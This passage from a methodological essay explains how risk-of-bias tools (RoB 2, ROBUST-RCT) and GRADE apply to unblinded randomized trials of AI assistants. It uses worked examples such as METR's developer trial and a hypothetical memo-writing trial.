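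The error arises because the controls who stay are all strong, while the AI users who stay include weak students who kept working because of the chatbot. Random assignment makes the full arms comparable, but selecting people by how long they worked removes that balance. A regression that controls for working time can be biased for the same reason. So can an adjustment for expectations recorded after assignment, because those may also depend on both the arm and the student's ability.

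If the researchers had tested the students' ability beforehand, they could compare students of similar ability and find the correct 5 points. But students may also stay because they are interested in the case or need the money, and researchers can't measure every reason. It is safer to report working time as a separate result and to adjust the main estimate only for information collected before assignment.

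Researchers can study the effect of effort by randomizing the time limit, giving half of each arm two hours and the other half three. Comparing the halves shows how much the third hour changes students' results with and without the chatbot, but not what students would have achieved if both arms had been equally motivated.

### The 2026 guidelines

Kelly and colleagues include several of these precautions in their 33 guidelines for AI trials. They ask researchers to report whether participants, staff, outcome assessors and analysts were blinded, and to state when blinding participants was impossible. They list a placebo interface among the control conditions but don't explain how to build one that could pass for a chatbot. They also recommend measuring motivation and attitudes to AI before random assignment, but don't specifically call for measuring expectations again once participants know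 their arm.

The guideline on effort needs the most care. It warns that access to AI may motivate people more and so confound estimates of productivity, and it recommends reporting results "with and without time controls". Reporting both is better than reporting only the adjusted result, but the adjusted result isn't necessarily closer to the truth, as the example shows.

Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and call for expert review and pilot testing before people use the framework to design or judge studies, but they also offer it as a checklist for planning studies. Many of the individual practices have a long record in medicine and psychology. The adaptations to AI are less certain, and a small team may not be able to follow all 33 guidelines at once.

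## How should GRADE rate a trial whose participants knew their arm?

Reviewers who use GRADE don't have to lower a rating just because participants knew their arm. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials that compared wearing compression stockings on long flights with not wearing them. Passengers can tell whether they are wearing stockings, yet the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots has high certainty. The evidence that they reduce swelling, from six of the trials, has only low certainty because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the people using it knew who had worn stockings.

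Reviewers using GRADE first judge the risk of bias in each trial, separately for each outcome. They then decide whether the problems are serious enough to lower the rating of all the evidence on that outcome.

### Does extra effort count as a deviation in RoB 2?

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in individual trials (Cochrane, 2019). Reviewers answer set questions about five areas: randomization, deviations from the intended interventions, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. They use the answers to judge each area as low risk, some concerns or high risk. By default, a high risk in any one area makes the overall risk high, according to Cochrane's FAQ.

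Reviewers first consider participants' knowledge of their arm when they assess deviations from the intended interventions. They record whether participants and staff knew the assignments. In a chatbot trial both did, but that alone doesn't count against the trial, because the judgement depends on how people acted on that knowledge.

| What reviewers conclude about an open trial | Judgement |
|---|---|
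| The trial caused no deviations | Low risk |
| There is no information about deviations | Some concerns |
| There were deviations, but they probably didn't affect the outcome or were balanced between the arms | Some concerns |
| There were deviations that probably affected the outcome, and nothing shows that they were balanced | High risk |

Reviewers also check that the analysis kept everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. A trial that used the "amnesty" suggested by practitioners would fail this check if researchers then excluded the control students who admitted using a chatbot. Cochrane warns that wrongly excluding fewer than 5% of participants can sometimes change a result substantially.

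When reviewers want to know the effect of assigning people to an arm, they count a deviation only if it arose because of the trial, broke the protocol and affected the outcome. The table applies these three criteria to the invented memo trial, assuming that each behaviour changed the marks.

| Behaviour | Did the trial cause it? | Did it break the protocol? | Is it a deviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
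| An AI user works harder because she trusts the chatbot | Probably not | No | No |
| A control student works harder to beat the AI arm | Yes | No | No |
| A disappointed control student makes less effort | Yes | Only if he leaves before the required time | Sometimes |
| A control student secretly uses a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Effort driven by expectation therefore doesn't normally count. The AI user did what the protocol allowed, and she would probably work just as hard if her employer gave her the chatbot. Cochrane's example is a control patient who feels unlucky and looks for the treatment elsewhere, as in the last row.

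Cochrane warns that people who know their assignment are more likely to differ in their health-related behaviour. But it tells reviewers to record a deviation only if they have evidence, or strong reason to believe, that the trial led people to depart from the assigned interventions. Reviewers may override the tool's default judgements, though they would need a good reason to treat ordinary hard work as a departure.

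Psychotherapy researchers, who can't blind their patients either, read the question in much the same way. Metapsy, a project that combines psychotherapy trials, explains how it uses RoB 2 in *Deviations from intended interventions*. Its examples of influential deviations in a depression trial are receiving the psychotherapy under study or taking antidepressants.

A memo trial in which nobody cheated could therefore be at low risk of bias from deviations even if all of the uplift came from belief. This suits the employer's question, but not a question about what the chatbot contributes apart from belief. Cochrane similarly advises that blinding is inappropriate in trials that compare strategies for people who will know what care they are getting, but essential in trials that aim to remove placebo effects. In trials, for example, patients who receive acupuncture for pain tend to do better than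 those who receive nothing, but not importantly better than those who receive a sham.

Researchers can improve their rating by reporting what the control arm did. If they don't report whether controls used AI, reviewers record "some concerns." Guyatt advises researchers who can't blind a trial to document any other treatments that participants receive. In an AI trial, this record would include network logs and answers to an anonymous question about chatbot use.

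### Who measured the outcome?

RoB 2 has separate questions about measurement. Reviewers check whether the method was suitable and the same in both arms. They then identify the outcome assessor and check whether that person knew the assignment. If so, they judge whether this knowledge could have influenced the assessment and, if it could, whether it probably did. The rating is "some concerns" if influence was possible but unlikely, and "high risk" if it was likely.

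Four outcomes from the same memo trial could receive different risk-of-bias judgements. A mark from a blinded grader is at low risk. So is the number of citations that a program finds in a legal database, even if the person running the program knows the arms, because the count requires no judgement from her. A mark from a grader who knows the arms raises at least some concerns, as does a student's estimate of the time she saved, which is probably at high risk.

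Cochrane treats participants as the assessors of anything they report about themselves, even if a blinded interviewer asks the questions and records the answers. An independent interviewer may discourage flattering answers, but participants still know whether they had AI assistance. The full guidance adds that this knowledge is more likely to influence their answers when they hold strong beliefs about the treatment and when the comparison is with no treatment. Both conditions apply to most trials that compare AI with no AI.

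### A tool that counts expectations

A newer tool, ROBUST-RCT, treats the participants' side of the problem more strictly. Its manual is *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in SysTematic reviews-for Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), from the CLARITY research group at McMaster University in Canada. The tool has separate items for blinding participants, healthcare providers and outcome assessors. For each item, reviewers first record whether the blinding took place, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", then judge whether its absence mattered, from "definitely low" to "definitely high" risk.

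Under CLARITY, reviewers consider two ways that participants' knowledge of their arm can change an outcome. Participants may seek other treatments, which RoB 2 also covers, but their expectations may affect the outcome directly. Reviewers consider whether expectations probably differed between the arms, which is more likely when one arm gets an inactive control than when both get an active treatment. They also consider whether expectations could change the outcome in question.

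CLARITY's examples all come from trials whose patients knew their treatment:

| Comparison | Outcome | Risk from participants' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Two ways of rejoining the oesophagus after surgery | Death in hospital | Definitely low |
| The same two operations | Length of hospital stay | Probably low |
| Ibuprofen with or without paracetamol | Back pain | Probably high |
| Standard care with or without melatonin | Sleep quality | Definitely high |

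None of these outcomes depends on hard work the way a memo does. But CLARITY's reasoning would probably lead to a "probably high" risk-of-bias rating for marks in the memo trial, because students in the AI arm expect more help and students who expect to succeed may work longer. Outcome assessment would still be rated "definitely low" because the graders are blinded. If the trial instead compared two unnamed chatbots, the students' expectations would be similar and the participant item would probably be low.

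Reviewers who agree on every fact about a trial can therefore still rate it differently if they use different tools. RoB 2 is the better choice when belief is part of the effect of interest, and ROBUST-RCT is better when it isn't. Reviewers who use ROBUST-RCT to assess the effect of access should discount effort that users would also make outside the trial, and explain why.

Guyatt and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers using RoB 2 often disagreed with each other, and they note that experience with ROBUST-RCT is still limited. They consider ROBUST-RCT well suited to Core GRADE, their simplified version of GRADE, which is unsurprising because some of the same people developed both.

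### How many flaws make a trial high-risk?

Reviewers using Core GRADE rate each trial as having either a low or a high risk of bias. They have to decide how many high-risk items make a trial high risk overall, and existing reviews differ. One review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding required one item, a review of red meat required two, and a review of fractures among people taking antipsychotics required three. Guyatt and colleagues accept a threshold of one or two but consider a higher one questionable. They also admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias results in actual bias, and that nobody is likely to find out.

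In AI trials, the final rating could depend on how many high-risk items reviewers require before they classify a trial as high risk under ROBUST-RCT. If one is enough, almost every trial that compares AI with no AI on a long task will be high risk, however carefully the researchers blinded the graders. If reviewers require two, blinding the graders can keep a trial in the low-risk group. Reviewers should choose the threshold before they see the results.

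### Weighing the trials together

After sorting the trials into high and low risk of bias, reviewers check how much weight each group carries in the combined estimate. Larger and more precise trials get more weight. If high-risk trials carry more than 65% of the weight, or at least 55% under a stricter rule, reviewers combine all the trials and usually lower the rating. If low-risk trials carry an appreciable share, reviewers compare the two groups' results.

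Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which trials at low risk of bias carried 69% of the weight. The drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in those trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials (P = 0.045 for the difference). The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't lower the certainty rating. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the two groups of trials had similar weights, and colostrum brought forward full feeding by 4.2 days in one group and 3.5 days in the other. Because the high-risk trials didn't appear to be biased, the reviewers used all the trials and again didn't lower the rating.

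That comparison can mislead when there are few trials, because a test with little data may miss a real difference between the groups. Reviewers may then treat biased trials as unbiased because the confidence intervals are wide.

When reviewers do lower a rating, the number of levels depends on how large the bias might be. Schünemann and colleagues lower it by one or two levels for a RoB 2 judgement of "high risk", and by one level or none for "some concerns". Their example of a two-level reduction is a trial of back surgery with poor allocation concealment, in which unblinded surgeons gave a crude rating of their patients' recovery.

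### When no blinded trial exists

For most questions about AI assistants, there are no trials with blinded participants to compare with the open ones. If reviewers judge the open trials to be at high risk of bias, those trials carry 100% of the weight, and reviewers can't use a comparison to clear them, as they could with the colostrum trials. They will then normally lower the rating, unless the likely direction of the bias makes this unnecessary. If they judge the same trials to be at low risk, the rating stays where it was. The rating therefore depends on a judgement that reviewers can't check against the results.

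Experiments that vary how researchers describe the same chatbot could provide part of the missing evidence. If a large experiment of this kind found that expectations hardly changed the marks, reviewers would have a good reason to treat open trials of similar tasks as being at low risk of bias.

Computer-assisted colonoscopy is one of the few cases where reviewers can compare blinded and open trials, but the three trials described earlier are too few to show whether blinding changes the result.

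### Three illustrative ratings

These ratings are illustrations, not the work of a GRADE panel. They cover three results described earlier: completion of the three main laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the time developers recorded in METR's 2025 trial, and those developers' own estimates of how much AI had sped them up. GRADE normally rates all the studies of a question together, but here each rating covers one trial. Each rating concerns the effect of access to AI for the same kinds of people, tasks and tools as in that trial, and assumes the trial had no serious problems unrelated to blinding.

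| | Laboratory tasks | Recorded time | Developers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result with AI | Risk ratio for success 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 19% longer (2% to 39%) | 20% shorter |
| RoB 2, measurement | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
| Starting level | High | High | Low |
| Reduction for risk of bias | None | None | One level |
| Reduction for imprecision | Two levels | One level | Not considered |
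| Certainty | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Certainty if expectations cost another level | Very low | Low | Very low |

**Laboratory tasks.** Staff who didn't know the arms measured success, mostly with instruments and fixed thresholds, so the risk of bias from measurement is low. Hong and colleagues changed a threshold before unblinding, but this needn't raise the risk, since Cochrane generally accepts changes to an analysis plan that researchers make using blinded data. Deviations from the intended interventions are harder to judge. The laboratory blocked AI tools for controls, but they could have asked a chatbot at home during the eight weeks. Reviewers who can't rule this out would record "some concerns", although the table doesn't lower the rating for it.

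Imprecision is the main problem, because only nine of 153 people succeeded. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the interval for AI's effect runs from about 5 fewer successes per 100 people to 11 more. The tool could therefore be harmful or very useful, which justifies lowering the rating by two levels.

The developers logged their own hours, so their belief in AI could have influenced the times they recorded, but the screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown. Reviewers can therefore reasonably record "some concerns" rather than "high risk" for this outcome, and not lower the rating.

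Some developers also said being in the experiment led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. The trial caused this, but METR allowed any amount of AI use on those tasks, so the unproductive use isn't a deviation under RoB 2. The rating falls one level for imprecision because the confidence interval runs from almost no slowdown to a large one.

**Developers' estimates.** Each developer gave one overall estimate after working both with and without AI, so nobody compared answers between randomly assigned groups. Randomizing the tasks doesn't protect these estimates from bias, and they are closer to evidence from a single group of users. Guyatt and colleagues start such evidence at low certainty and almost always lower it to very low. Here the developers' strong beliefs about AI are reason enough to lower it.

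If METR had asked developers to rate their productivity after each task, it could have compared the ratings from tasks with and without AI. That evidence would have started at high certainty but probably lost one or two levels because the developers knew which tasks allowed AI.

The two METR results are rated two levels apart even though they come from the same people in the same trial. Participants' knowledge of the condition matters much less when they write down a duration than when they judge what AI did for them. The laboratory result has the best-blinded measurement of the three but is rated lower than the recorded time because so few people succeeded.

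### Counting each flaw once

A reviewer who distrusts the developers' estimates might lower the rating for risk of bias, because the developers knew when they had AI, and again for indirectness, because the estimates measure perceived rather than actual speed. If the reason for distrust is the same both times, this counts one flaw twice. In the stocking trials, however, the swelling assessments were unblinded and the scale had not been validated. Blinding the assessors would not have validated the scale, so these were two separate flaws and each could lower the rating.

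Guyatt and colleagues warn that some risk-of-bias tools can lead to double counting because they include items that GRADE treats as indirectness or imprecision. In AI trials, the small number of successes in the laboratory belongs under imprecision, and any difference between the people or AI tools in a trial and those a reviewer cares about belongs under indirectness.

Indirectness lowers the rating further when the question is broader than the trial. Hong's participants were mostly undergraduates using models from mid-2025, so a government asking whether today's models help determined attackers would need to lower the rating again, to very low. METR's time result would fall to low or very low for a company choosing current coding tools, especially since METR's follow-up suggests that newer tools may save time.

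Reviewers can also lower a rating twice for the same effect of belief. If the question is how much the chatbot would help if belief had no effect, the memo trial used the wrong comparison, because its controls knew they had no AI. A reviewer using RoB 2 could lower the rating for indirectness, while one using ROBUST-RCT would already have counted expectations as a risk of bias. Either approach is defensible, but a reviewer should not lower the rating on both grounds.

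### Should a flaw nobody can avoid lower the rating?

Reviewers disagree about how much to lower a trial's rating when blinding was impossible. Those who favor lowering it argue that certainty describes how far we can trust an estimate, regardless of how hard the researchers tried. If a programmer's beliefs about the AI distorted her report, the report is distorted even if METR couldn't have hidden the AI from her. Cochrane takes this position on measurement, advising reviewers not to ignore a possible bias just because nobody could have blinded the assessor.

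The opposing argument is that lowering the rating of every open trial by one level penalizes whole classes of treatment, including surgery, psychotherapy and AI assistance, without evidence that the results are wrong. No open trial of AI assistance could then exceed moderate certainty. A careful trial, with thorough monitoring and graders who don't know each participant's arm, could also get the same rating as a careless one, which would give researchers less reason to take those precautions.

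RoB 2, Cochrane's newer tool for assessing risk of bias, gives some support to this argument. *RoB 2*, the 2019 paper that introduced it, lists confusion about whether an unblinded trial was automatically at high risk as one of the problems with the earlier tool. Reviewers can now judge an unblinded trial to be at low risk. In a published response to the paper, one reader called the likely loss of strictness "a retrograde step" and was particularly worried about unblinded trials with subjective outcomes.

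Cochrane points out that the medical comparisons of blinded and open trials don't apply where blinding isn't feasible, so neither defenders nor critics of open trials can use them to show whether AI trials are biased.

The case for lowering the rating is strong when participants report their own benefit, which both METR's developers and Kosch's participants misjudged. It is weak for a short test with a fixed time limit and automated scoring, where participants have little opportunity to act on their beliefs. Long tasks with objective scores are harder to rate, because knowing the arm can affect the score, but only by changing how participants work. For these, reviewers should look for evidence about effort, dropout and hidden AI use, and lower the rating if the behaviour they find or strongly suspect could change the conclusion.

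Losing a level of certainty doesn't mean that the true effect is smaller than estimated. An employer choosing between a chatbot with moderate-certainty evidence and a training course with high-certainty evidence may still prefer the chatbot if its estimated benefit is much larger.

### The direction of the bias

Reviewers don't need to lower a rating for a bias if correcting for it would only strengthen the conclusion. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of trials that added the malaria drug primaquine to an existing treatment. Clinicians who know that a patient is taking an extra drug may be quicker to blame it for symptoms, which would make the drug look more harmful. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers didn't lower the rating for lack of blinding.

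That reasoning depends on predicting the direction of the bias correctly. Xu's team found that drugs looked safer, on average, in trials whose participants weren't blinded, which is the opposite of what the primaquine reviewers assumed. RoB 2 lets reviewers record the direction as "unpredictable", and that will be the right answer for many AI trials.

In AI trials, the same bias can weaken one claim and strengthen another.

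| Reaction among controls | Measured uplift | Claim that AI gives a large benefit or creates a danger | Claim that AI gives little uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentful demoralization | Too high | Weaker | Stronger |
| Compensatory rivalry or secret AI use | Too low | Stronger | Weaker |

Confidence in the AI arm works like demoralization, but only if the question is what the tool contributes apart from belief.

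In a hypothetical large trial, novices attempt a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory task, and 22% succeed with a chatbot, compared with 20% without it. The 95% interval for the difference is −2 to 6 percentage points. A government has decided that an uplift of 15 points would justify restrictions. If disappointed controls gave up early, the real uplift is even smaller, so demoralization doesn't threaten the conclusion that the uplift is below the threshold.

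Rivalry could threaten it. Even at the top of the interval, extra effort would need to have added 9 points to the controls' success rate to hide an uplift of 15. Only about 11% of controls would have succeeded without that effort, so rivalry would have almost doubled their success rate. Reviewers can ask whether that is plausible for the task. It probably isn't in an afternoon's test that depends on specialist knowledge, but it might be over several weeks if success depends mainly on persistence.

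If the trial had instead found success rates of 40% and 20%, demoralization would be the greater concern. If disappointment had lowered the control group's success rate by 6 points, the real uplift would be 14 points, just below the government's threshold. A company that wanted to use the same data to advertise the chatbot's benefits would face the same problem.

If bias would work against a conclusion, that can prevent a lower rating for risk of bias, but it doesn't make up for imprecision. Even if every bias in Hong's trial had favoured the AI arm, its interval would be too wide to show that AI gives novices little help.
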